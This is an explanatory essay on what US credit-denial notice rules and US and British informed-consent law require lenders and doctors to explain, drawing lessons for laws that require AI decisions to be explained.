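# Lessons from credit denial notices and medical consent law for laws that require AI to be explained

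## What lenders and doctors must explain, and why AI law looks to them

American law has long required lenders and doctors to explain themselves to people who know less than they do. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons. Congress added that duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 statute against discrimination in lending, in 1976. A doctor must tell a patient about a proposed treatment and get the patient's agreement before starting it. Lawyers call this agreement informed consent, and courts developed much of the law on it case by case during the twentieth century. Lawmakers who want companies and public bodies to explain their use of artificial intelligence (AI) now look to both duties.

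Suppose a woman applies for a credit card and two weeks later receives a letter denying her application because it scored too few points. The letter lists four reasons she scored poorly compared with other applicants: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on her credit bureau report. It also gives the name of the credit bureau that supplied her file, the lender's telephone number, and a paragraph on discrimination law. The four reasons come word for word from a sample letter by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the credit rules. The sample appears in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of forms that lenders may copy.

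Suppose a surgeon recommends removing a man's gallbladder. Before the operation, they discuss what the surgeon will do, what could go wrong and how likely that is, and what may happen if the man declines. He signs a form. That form must be in his chart before surgery begins, except in an emergency, according to *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A-Hospitals* (2024), guidance for hospital inspectors from CMS, the agency that runs the public Medicare insurance programme.

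### After the decision, and before it

The letter to the card applicant is an adverse action notice. "Adverse action" covers more than a flat refusal. The statute, as the Fifth Circuit's *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983) quotes it, also includes revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and declining to lend substantially the amount or on substantially the terms the applicant asked for. (The Fifth Circuit is a federal appeals court.)

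The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the detailed rules under ECOA called Regulation B, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender may state its reasons then, or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them, in which case it has another 30 days to answer. If both sides use all their time, the applicant could learn the reasons about four months after applying. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all this orally, and a business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

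The lender must name its principal reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets no fixed number, but the agency thinks listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

The lender must explain a denial even when the damaging information came from someone else. In the sample letters, the lender states that the credit bureau played no part in the decision and cannot supply reasons for it. Under a second federal statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the applicant can get a free copy of her credit report if she asks within 60 days, and she can dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete. The notice rules do not require the lender to reconsider, but she can telephone the lender, complain to the federal agency named in the letter, sue, or apply elsewhere. After General Motors' finance company refused him $12,000 towards a BMW, Terry Fischl, the plaintiff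 in the 1983 case, obtained his credit report on the day the letter came, rang the company, and soon borrowed the money from a local bank at a lower rate.

In medicine, the duty to explain arises earlier, before the patient decides on treatment. Under the American Medical Association's ethics opinion *2.1.1 Informed Consent* (2024), physicians should first assess whether the patient can understand the information and decide independently. They should then present the diagnosis, if known, the nature and purpose of the treatment they recommend, and the burdens, risks and expected benefits of every option, including no treatment. Finally, they should record the conversation and the patient's decision. How much detail about risk the law requires depends on which risks count as material, meaning they would matter to the patient's decision under the legal standard in force.

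For surgery, CMS expects hospitals to ensure that the practitioner responsible for the operation obtains the patient's consent. Its inspectors read at least six surgical patients' records to check that the consent forms predate the operations, and they interview two or three patients about the consent discussion. In an emergency, if nobody can make decisions for an incapacitated patient, the physician may treat first and explain at the earliest opportunity.

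A patient who has heard the explanation can ask questions, agree, choose another option or refuse. The AMA's *1.1.3 Patient Rights* (2022) adds the rights to a second opinion and to copies of the medical records. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in Britain, likewise says in *Decision making and consent* that doctors should discuss the option of taking no action. Patients' choices have limits. For example, they cannot insist on a treatment outside acceptable medical practice.

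The surgeon's and the lender's duties differ in kind because one comes before a decision and the other comes after. The man with the gallbladder still has to decide, so the surgeon must tell him what may happen under each option and how probable it is. The card applicant is reading about a decision that the lender has already made, so the lender must tell her what counted against her. If the information is poor, he may undergo an operation he would have refused, while she may send the same application to another lender or leave a mistake in her file.

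### What the two duties are for

Congress had three purposes for the credit notice, set out in a 1976 Senate report that the Fifth Circuit quoted. The first was to deter discrimination. The senators called the duty to explain "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination, reasoning that lenders who know they must explain a refusal will be less inclined to refuse for a forbidden reason. The second was to teach applicants where they fell short, for example by having lived in the area only a short time, recently changed jobs or already owing too much. The third was to let people correct mistakes. In Fischl's credit report, the bureau had listed one of his two current jobs as a past one and recorded a Sears account in good standing as a mere inquiry.

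A notice could serve one of these purposes well and fail at the others, because they depend on different people. Deterrence, if it happens, affects the lender's conduct, so it could succeed even if every applicant threw the notice away. Education works only if applicants understand the notice and can act on it. For correction, the stated reason must lead applicants to the faulty entry, and they must be able to tell that the entry is wrong.

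The CFPB recently narrowed its reading of the discrimination ban that the notice is meant to support. In April 2026 it amended Regulation B and took the position that ECOA does not authorise liability for "disparate impact", meaning neutral-looking policies that fall harder on a protected group (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). Lenders must still give specific reasons when they deny credit.

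The purposes of informed consent come from a different tradition. *Making Health Care Decisions* (President's Commission, 1982), a medical ethics report to the US president and Congress, traces the practice to two values, personal well-being and self-determination. It treats adults as entitled to accept or reject care based on their own values and goals. Informed consent also serves well-being because patients want different things from treatment, and a doctor who does not know what a patient cares about may recommend the wrong option. The GMC accordingly tells doctors to find out what matters to the patient before they discuss benefits and harms.

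Self-determination and better choices usually go together, but not always. A patient who understands the odds and refuses an operation that most surgeons would advise has exercised self-determination, whatever then happens to her health. The commission accepted this, but it was much less willing to accept paperwork in place of a conversation. It wrote that valid consent is "not a ritual to be equated with reciting the contents of a form".

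The Senate's account of the credit notice puts restraining the lender first, but the commission's two values for medical consent don't include restraining the doctor. Anyone who borrows from both regimes for AI has to decide which of these purposes the new duty should serve.

### Explaining a decision and describing a system

A decision explanation, such as the card applicant's letter, gives a person the reasons for one decision about them. A system disclosure gives the public, a customer or a regulator information about an AI system as a whole, such as its purpose, tests and risks.

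A lender can have reason to explain both its individual decisions and the scoring model behind them. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) discusses the letters ECOA requires alongside SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing model risk. The Federal Reserve asked banks to document a model's design choices, data sources and assumptions, to test it, and to give independent staff enough standing to challenge it. None of this would help a card applicant find out why her score fell short. An official who wanted to know whether the model refuses one group more often than another would have to compare thousands of applications, so her letter would not help.

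Medicine has its own system disclosures in drug labels and package inserts, which federal rules govern separately from consent. The consent conversation is not quite a system disclosure or a decision explanation. It concerns one patient, but it comes before the decision, and the surgeon's risk figures come from other people who had the operation. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues judge it a better match for explanations of individual AI outputs than for accounts of a whole model, because it is rooted in a relationship between two people. They also list what someone might want to know about a model. Some of these questions, such as how it arrived at a particular prediction and which factors weighed most, call for a decision explanation. Others, such as how it works in general and what data its developers trained it on, call for a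 system disclosure. A law that requires "an explanation" without specifying which kind lets companies supply whichever is easier.

### Why AI lawmakers study them

The duty to explain credit denials applied to AI without any new statute. Congress wrote ECOA long before lenders commonly used algorithms, but lenders must send the same letter whether a loan officer or a machine-learning model turned the applicant down. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published for banks in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that the reasons are harder to identify with a model because its output may depend on complicated relationships among many inputs. The CFPB has shifted on how much this difficulty should count. Under the first Trump administration, it stressed the rules' flexibility. In a 2022 circular, it warned lenders that a model's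 complexity did not excuse failing to give reasons, but it withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The underlying regulation remains, so lenders have years of experience with a problem that other users of AI are only starting to face under newer statutes on automated decisions.

Researchers also look to medicine because doctors explain technical matters to lay people every day. Menon and colleagues point out that a doctor who relied on intuition may partly reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. Engineers do something uncomfortably similar when they use a second, simpler method to explain an opaque model. The team, drawn from computer science, sociology, engineering and medicine, does not want AI law to copy informed consent. They suggest that the required detail could vary with risk, which is the idea behind a tiered mandate, a legal duty whose demands rise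 in steps. They also warn that any rule encourages bare-minimum compliance, and they advise policymakers to ask for evidence. O'Shaughnessy cites analysts who argue that consumers can rarely act on credit denial notices.

### Five questions for either duty

Whether the two regimes are good models depends on how they perform, and it is possible to ask the same five questions of each.

Reasons differ in how specific they are. "Type of occupation" at least directs the card applicant to one line of her application, while a statement that she didn't meet the lender's standards would fit everyone the lender refused. Stock wording is boilerplate if it would be the same even if the recipient's relevant facts were different. A consent form can consist largely of boilerplate, such as a single list of complications used for every gallbladder patient in the hospital.

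An explanation of a past decision is true, or faithful, if it accurately reports what the decision depended on, whether or not it sounds plausible. A lender could believably cite insufficient bank references for refusing a card, but those references may have had no effect on the applicant's score. In medical consent there is no past decision to report, so an explanation is true if the surgeon correctly describes the risks, the alternatives and the reasons for the recommendation.

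People may not understand the explanation they receive. A credit applicant may not know what a bank reference is, or that an "inquiry" can mean a lender looking at her file. A surgeon's patient may sign a consent form without understanding the odds, so the signature is evidence of agreement but only weak evidence of comprehension.

An explanation can also be judged by whether the affected person can use it. One use is recourse, a change the person can make that would lead to a different decision. The applicant's four reasons differ greatly in how much recourse they offer. She can stop applying for other cards for a while, but she is unlikely to change her occupation to get this one. Another use is to contest the decision, which means challenging it as wrong and having someone review it. If half the inquiries on her report belong to a stranger with a similar name, she has grounds for a dispute.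 A patient uses the information to make a choice, which is harder on a trolley outside the operating theatre than at home a week earlier.

Nobody can tell from a denial letter or consent form alone whether the duty to explain changes how lenders and doctors decide, because any effect would come before the document is written. O'Shaughnessy reports that an officer at one creditor thought the notices make developers consider, for each variable, whether they would be happy to admit publicly that the model depends on it. But a less scrupulous lender could keep the variable and give it a milder name, and a surgeon could add a page to the consent form and still recommend the same operations to the same patients.

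## What counts as a specific reason for refusing credit

Congress required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit but never defined "specific". Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, which contains the core of ECOA, a refused applicant has a right to a statement of reasons, which is adequate only if it contains "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". The original Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status alone. The 1976 amendments added the duty to give reasons, extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and gave lenders a year to prepare.

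Congress left the details to the Federal Reserve Board, then gave that job to the CFPB in 2010. The Board's Regulation B told lenders to state their "principal" reasons, a word that isn't in the statute. Without that limit, a lender whose scoring system uses forty factors might list every one on which an applicant fell slightly short. Regulation B requires the lender to decide which shortfalls were the main ones, and two careful lenders can decide differently.

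### Naming a factor

Under Regulation B, a lender cannot give as its reason that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low. In its official comments, the CFPB defines an acceptable reason mainly by requiring that the stated reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

What counts as a specific reason depends on how the lender decides. If a loan officer uses her own judgement, the reasons must come from the parts of the file she reviewed. If a scoring system decides, they must come from the factors it scores. The lender cannot leave out a principal factor because it would puzzle the applicant. The CFPB gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. Some lenders score an application first and then pass it to an officer. If the applicant fails at one of those stages, the reasons must come from that stage.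 If the applicant's score neither clearly passes nor clearly fails and the officer then refuses credit, the reasons must come from both. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy. A lender that had enough information to decide cannot give an incomplete application as the reason.

Under one comment on Regulation B, lenders have to explain much less than the other comments seem to require. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short, though most people could guess that. "Age of automobile" is harder to interpret, since a car might count against its owner for being old and unreliable or for being new and expensive. An applicant who reads "type of occupation" doesn't learn which occupations score well. So a specific reason under Regulation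 B must accurately name a factor, but it need not be an explanation in the everyday sense.

The sample forms encourage short answers too. The general form in Appendix C has a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "length of employment", "no credit file" and "bankruptcy", followed by a blank for anything else. A lender that uses the form properly has met its duty to state reasons. But if the lender's real reason is missing from the checklist, the CFPB expects it to add the reason or write it in the blank, and ticking the "closest identifiable factor" does not comply. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". Still, a lender's lawyers will feel safer using a printed phrase than writing their own.

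### Two courts on vague reasons

GMAC, General Motors' finance company, gave Terry Fischl one reason in its letter refusing him the BMW loan: "credit references are insufficient". The credit supervisor's own reasons were more specific. He thought Fischl's credit history was too short and too thin, and he saw no sign that Fischl had ever kept up monthly payments as large as the car would require. Fischl was paying $564.80 a month on his mortgage at the time, but GMAC ignored debts secured on property.

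The trial judge thought the letter was good enough because the Federal Reserve's checklist then included the nearly identical phrase "insufficient credit references". The Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling in 1983. Its first reason relied on a subtle difference in wording. The judges thought the official phrase suggested too few references, while GMAC's suggested that something was wrong with the ones Fischl had.

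The judges' second ground would also rule out the official phrase. Even if the two phrases meant the same thing, Fischl could not tell what would count as "sufficient". A GMAC employee admitted at trial that the phrase could cover many things. As a result, the judges found, Fischl could not improve his application, correct a mistake in his record or guard against discrimination. GMAC had given him better reasons when he telephoned, but the judges held that this did not make up for the inadequate written notice. They also noted that the retailer Montgomery Ward had already consented to a court order, obtained by the Justice Department, that barred it from writing "insufficient credit references" without saying in what respect.

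Three years later a federal trial court in Missouri refused to follow them. In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), the department store had refused Sara Higgins a store card because she scored too few points. When she asked why, the company named the three factors that had hurt her score most: "credit bureau/delinquent history", "type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references". She wrote twice more and got the same form letter each time. In the lawsuit she argued that she could not have known what the second and third reasons meant. Penney's system preferred applicants with a current account to those with only savings, and she had neither a major bank card nor a petrol card.

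The judge called it a close question and ruled for Penney. He thought Higgins had understood the first reason, since her letters disputed that she had ever paid late. As for the others, she knew she had only a savings account, so "type of bank accounts" pointed her towards the problem, even if she had to deduce it. He rejected *Fischl* mainly because of the Federal Reserve's comment that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted. In his view, a court that required GMAC to say how the references fell short was overruling the regulator. He added that without the regulations he would probably have found a violation, and that Penney could easily have told Higgins more.

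Both courts quoted the same Senate report, but they reached opposite results because they applied different tests. The Fifth Circuit asked what Fischl could do with the reason, while the Missouri judge asked whether Penney's reasons were about as detailed as the regulator's samples. *Fischl* fits Congress's stated purposes better. But the comment that the judge relied on in *Higgins* is still in force, so a lender that accurately names its factors has a good argument that it has done enough.

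Regulators have since rewritten the checklist, making some reasons more specific and others less so. The version in force when Higgins sued had 19 reasons and a blank. Today's form splits "insufficient credit references" into an insufficient number and an unacceptable type, which removes the ambiguity that troubled the Fifth Circuit. "Insufficient income" has become "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". But "too short a period of residence" has become "length of residence", which no longer states that the period was too short.

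### One refusal, two lawful notices

Accuracy is harder to judge when a lender has to choose among many small shortfalls. A simple scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. The total doesn't show which factors led to a refusal, so the lender needs a benchmark for deciding where the applicant did badly. The CFPB's comments describe two acceptable benchmarks. One is the average number of points on each factor among applicants whose totals were at or just above the pass mark, and the other is the average among all applicants. With either benchmark, the reasons for refusal are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

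This example uses an invented scorecard with four factors and a pass mark of 135. "Utilisation" is the share of the applicant's existing credit limits that she has used. More points are better on every factor, so a low score for inquiries means she has had many.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, barely passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20 | 35 | 15 | 45 | 25 |
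| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 25 |
| Inquiries | 15 | 35 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Employment | 25 | 28 | 3 | 40 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 138 | 48 | 170 | 80 |

Suppose the lender states two reasons. It would name inquiries and utilisation under the first method, and utilisation and payment history under the second. Both notices would be lawful, even though the applicant, her score and the refusal are the same.

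The lists differ because people who barely pass are not typical applicants. In this example, they only just pass because they tend to have mediocre payment histories and use a lot of their credit, though they partly offset this by applying for credit less often. She therefore stands out from them for her inquiries, but from the average applicant, who passes comfortably with 170 points, for her payment history.

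It would be hard to call either notice false, since the system scored every factor named and she fell short on each. But the CFPB also forbids a lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason, and inquiries are the top reason under one method but don't appear in the notice under the other. The two rules are consistent only if "principal" means principal by the benchmark the lender has chosen. A lender could avoid the problem here by listing all four factors, but it could not list every factor on a fifteen-factor scorecard, since the CFPB advises against giving more than four reasons.

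Neither method is designed to find the changes that would have got her approved. If she brought inquiries and utilisation up to the averages for people who barely passed, she would have 125 points and the lender would refuse her again. If she brought utilisation and payment history up to the averages for all applicants, she would have 140 and pass. The second notice happens to be more helpful in this case, partly because its benchmark is higher. No single factor was decisive, because even an extra 25 points for utilisation or payment history would leave her at 115.

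Lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either benchmark. This standard is loose because the two benchmarks can disagree. It was also written with scorecards in mind, which show the points for each factor. Many machine-learning models have no such points to compare.

### The second list in the letter

Many refused applicants get another set of reasons under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). A lender that used a credit score in refusing an applicant must give her the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. The law defines these as all the relevant reasons that hurt the score, in order of importance. The list generally stops at four, but there may be a fifth if the number of inquiries is a key factor. Regulation B does not require lenders to put their own principal reasons in any order.

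The key factors explain only the applicant's credit score, which usually comes from a credit bureau, while the principal reasons explain how the lender reached its decision from the score and everything else in the application. An applicant with a respectable score might be refused because her income is too low for the loan. Her letter would give "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as the reason and, further down, list up to five things that kept her score from being higher. Correcting all of them might not get her the loan. For that reason, the CFPB does not accept the key factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons.

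A lender also cannot simply say that it relied on a credit report. If it refused someone because the report showed unpaid debts, it must give the debts as the reason. The separate FCRA notice tells the applicant which bureau supplied the information, so that she can get a free copy of her report and check it. GMAC failed to give Fischl this notice and marked that part of his form "disclosure inapplicable". The trial judge agreed with GMAC because the report contained nothing bad and Fischl was refused the loan because of what was missing from it. The Fifth Circuit held that a lender must identify the bureau whenever it refuses credit partly because of information in a report, even if that information is favourable. Fischl's report also contained errors, and an applicant needs to know which bureau holds a report to get its errors corrected.

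Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the FCRA, unlike ECOA, also requires notices for some insurance and employment decisions. ECOA's requirement that decision-makers give their own specific reasons applies only to creditors. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a credit report must disclose that it used the report, but ECOA does not require it to explain the rejection.

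### Complex models and the checklist

By 2022 some lenders were using models so complicated that their own staff could not readily say why a particular applicant was refused credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB rejected complexity as an excuse and concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from stating its reasons accurately.

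The CFPB did not forbid lenders to use a second method to estimate the reasons for an opaque model's decisions. But it noted in a footnote that such methods only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with the least interpretable models.

In September 2023 the agency addressed the checklist in a second circular, later published in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. It was concerned about lenders using data from outside the credit file in their models, including records of what people buy. Applicants would not expect such data to matter, and the sample forms list nothing like it. In one example, a model refuses someone because of her profession. The lender might tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", reasoning that people in that profession earn less. The CFPB thought this would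 probably break the law, because the model had scored her profession.

Another example concerned a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague. The lender would likely have to give details, such as the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had accused a real lender, CompuCredit, of reducing customers' credit for using their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

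The CFPB also made a new argument from the "how or why" comment. Because a lender doesn't have to explain how a factor is connected to the risk of default, the agency said, it is all the more important that the lender name the factor precisely. An applicant who knows that her profession counted against her can at least ask why, but if she is told the reason was her income, she may spend a year trying to earn more.

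Critics in the lending industry objected that CFPB guidance sometimes went further than the rules it was supposed to interpret. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), a law firm's note to its clients, made this objection to the agency's guidance in general. It applies unevenly to these two circulars. The 2022 circular mostly quotes Regulation B and its comments, and its ban on models that nobody can explain follows from them, because a lender must state its reasons accurately and cannot do so without knowing them. The profession example isn't new either. The Federal Reserve had warned lenders against ticking the closest listed factor by 1983, when the Fifth Circuit quoted the warning in *Fischl*.

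The shopping example is more open to challenge. If "type of bank accounts" was specific enough in Sara Higgins's case, a lender could argue that "purchasing history" is too, and that which shops count against a customer is part of the "how". The CFPB would answer that when a model deducts points for visits to pawn shops, those visits are the actual factor, and "purchasing history" is too broad a description of it. That seems right for a model with a separate input for pawn shops, but it is less clear for one that condenses thousands of purchases into a single number.

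### What remains after the withdrawal

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave the same three reasons for all of them. It now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and made compliance cheaper. It was reducing its enforcement work to what statutes required, so it needed less guidance. And it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents.

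In the notice, the agency complained, much as the industry had, that guidance had often departed from the law and imposed burdens without the proper procedure. Its examples concerned wage advances and fees for account information, and it did not identify an error in either circular on credit denials. It said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, and that during its review it would give low priority to enforcement against companies that ignored the withdrawn guidance.

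The circulars never bound lenders by themselves. The CFPB had called the 2023 circular a general statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. ECOA, Regulation B, the official comments and the instructions to the sample forms all remain. A lender must still state specific and principal reasons, draw them from the factors it actually used, and not just tick the closest reason on a sample form. Those rules contain no exception for AI. But lenders have lost an official answer to questions the older text leaves open, such as how specifically they must describe a person's purchases.

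Lawyers on both sides largely agreed that the withdrawal left the law itself unchanged. "The law is still the law," said Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, and she said consumers' lawyers could still cite the old guidance for its reasoning. Venable advised companies to document how their policies match the statute and regulations, and warned that state and federal enforcement and private lawsuits would continue. Even so, the practical risk to lenders has probably fallen, because an applicant has to suspect that the reason in her letter is wrong before she sues, and she can seldom find out.

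The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July and removed disparate impact from the regulation. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the agency adopted its proposal after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Greenberg Traurig, also a law firm, is unsure whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* notes that a lawsuit in the federal court in Washington seeks to overturn the rule.

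The CFPB did not change its comments on specific reasons, but the amendments could make an accurate reason less useful to the person who receives it. Suppose a lender's model marks down certain occupations held mostly by women. The lender must still write "type of occupation" if that was a principal reason. Before July 2026, a refused applicant could have used the notice to start a disparate impact claim and cited Regulation B in support. Now she would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the statute, or show that the lender meant to treat women differently.

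For banks with assets of $10 billion or less, other regulators enforce these rules in place of the CFPB. One is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks. On 4 November 2026 it published *Super Intelligence*, a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use what it calls "super intelligence" in their ordinary business.

Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticised the framework later that month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), which relied on the group's own material, Better Markets said the OCC had not addressed the risk of AI models refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also said banks would have to work out for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, who directs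 its AI work, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it could not explain a refusal.

The week before, the group had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. ECOA already covers refusals made with AI. A new guarantee would add to the law if it required lenders to say how a factor counted, or how far short the applicant fell. The audits would be a bigger change, because an auditor with access to the model could check whether the factors listed in the letters were the ones that led to the refusals.

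## What counts as enough information for a patient

The law required doctors to get a patient's agreement long before it required them to discuss risks. A surgeon who operated without agreement committed battery, the civil wrong of touching someone without permission, but the agreement was valid as long as the surgeon had described the operation honestly. In the 1950s, American courts began to ask whether the patient had also known enough to make a choice. They have never fully agreed on who decides how much information a patient needs.

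American states divide roughly evenly between two standards for what a doctor must tell a patient, according to *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020). Under the reasonable-doctor standard, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable practitioner would disclose in the same circumstances. Under the reasonable-patient standard, a doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. A doctor may therefore have to disclose a risk in one state but not in another. Cohen adds that some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

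### Three American cases

Martin Salgo was 55 and had such bad cramps in his legs that he limped. In January 1954, doctors at Stanford's hospital put a needle into his aorta through his back and injected a dye that shows up on X-rays. They found a blockage and injected more dye to see how far it extended. He woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed.

His surgeon had told him that his condition was serious and had outlined the test, but had not explained everything that might happen. Witnesses agreed that paralysis was a rare complication. The jury awarded Salgo $250,000, which the trial judge cut to $213,355. In the California Court of Appeal's *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957), the judges threw out the award because the jury had received bad instructions on negligence. Lawyers remember the case for a short passage on another instruction. The judges wrote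 that a doctor is liable for withholding facts a patient needs for an intelligent consent, but may use some discretion in discussing risk. LSU Law's *Informed Consent* gives the traditional view that informed consent litigation began here. (Some later papers credit the decision to the US Supreme Court, which had no part in it.)

*Salgo* left open how much discretion a doctor had. The court in Irma Natanson's case gave one answer. After surgery for breast cancer in 1955, she had radiation treatment with radioactive cobalt, which was then fairly new. Her radiologist, John Kline, testified that the soft tissue of the chest wall could tolerate about 5,000 roentgen, a unit of radiation, over three and a half weeks. An expert calculated that parts of her chest had received between 5,670 and 6,260. She lost skin, cartilage and bone in those areas.

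Kline said he had knowingly taken a "calculated risk", and a radiologist who testified for the defence had used doses of up to 9,000. But Natanson and her husband said Kline had not mentioned any danger, and Kline could barely remember the meeting. In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), the Kansas Supreme Court held that Kline had to disclose what a reasonable medical practitioner would disclose in similar circumstances. The court added that a doctor who treats a patient without informed consent commits malpractice, however skilful the treatment. It therefore gave patients a right to information but let the medical profession decide how much they received.

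Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI typist with severe pain between his shoulder blades. His neurosurgeon, William Spence, suspected a ruptured disc and recommended a laminectomy, which removes part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not ask for details. His mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, and Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the surgery in February 1959, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Nine years later he still needed crutches and was incontinent.

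At the trial, Spence put the risk of paralysis from a laminectomy at about 1%, even without a fall. He thought it was bad medicine to tell patients this, because they might refuse an operation they needed or do worse because they were afraid. Canterbury offered no evidence of what other surgeons disclosed, and the trial judge ruled against him without letting the jury decide.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ordered a new trial and refused to let medical custom determine what doctors must tell patients. The judges doubted that any real custom existed, since patients differ so much, and suspected that experts who described one were often just reporting what they would have done themselves. They also reasoned that if patients have the right to choose, doctors cannot have the final say over what patients are told. They defined a risk as material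 if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably consider it significant in deciding on the treatment.

The judges did not require doctors to disclose everything. A doctor need not mention dangers that most people know about, such as infection, or guess at one patient's private concerns. The judges also set no minimum percentage for a risk to be material. Even a very small chance of death or serious disablement could be material, and the new jury would decide whether a 1% risk of paralysis met that standard.

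### Three British cases

British courts took longer to adopt the reasonable-patient standard. Amy Sidaway had an operation on her neck in 1974 to relieve persistent pain, and it left her severely disabled. Her surgeon had not warned her of the less than 1% risk of damage to her spinal cord. She sued, and in 1985 she lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Many judges took the decision to mean that the *Bolam* test applied to warnings. Under that test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what he did, even if other doctors disagree.

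The judges in *Sidaway* gave quite different reasons. Lord Diplock would have let doctors decide which warnings to give unless the patient asked. Lord Scarman wanted a reasonable-patient test. Lord Bridge relied mainly on medical opinion but would have allowed a court to insist on an obviously necessary warning, such as one about a 10% risk of a stroke.

Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head emerges but its shoulders stick. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk, even though Montgomery said she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan explained in court that if she told diabetic women about the risk, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders stuck for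 12 minutes, and he was born with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

The Scottish courts applied *Bolam* and ruled for the health board. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously reversed that ruling and stopped applying *Bolam* to advice about risk. *A reasonable patient* (Gilmartin, 2015) reports that the case ended in an award of £5.25 million.

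British doctors must now disclose any risk to which a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance. They must also disclose a risk if they know, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. British judges took this second requirement from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye. For her, a risk to the good eye was far more serious than for most people.

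Doctors must also tell patients about reasonable alternatives. The court had to decide what "reasonable" meant in the case of Neil McCulloch, a 39-year-old who had gone into hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist did not offer him anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was no longer in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest in 2012, the day after going home. His family argued that she should have told him the drugs were an option.

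In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court applied *Bolam* to the question of which treatments a doctor must discuss, and ruled against the family. It gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments. If the doctor considers only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion agrees, she need not mention the other six. She must explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of all four.

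The family's lawyers had objected that this would let doctors control patients' options, contrary to *Montgomery*. The judges replied that a doctor should not have to discuss a treatment she considers clinically inappropriate, and that too many options could impair a patient's decision. Both points have force, but the objection is hard to dismiss entirely, because another responsible doctor may consider one of the six omitted treatments reasonable, and the patient won't know to ask for it.

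### The same risks under both standards

Canterbury would have lost under the reasonable-doctor standard because the only surgeon who testified about disclosure, Spence, was against it. Montgomery lost under that standard in Scotland because two experts supported McLellan, although two others supported her. The chance of harm hardly mattered in either case because the standard depends on what doctors say they would do. A doctor can leave a 10% risk unmentioned if enough respectable doctors would do the same.

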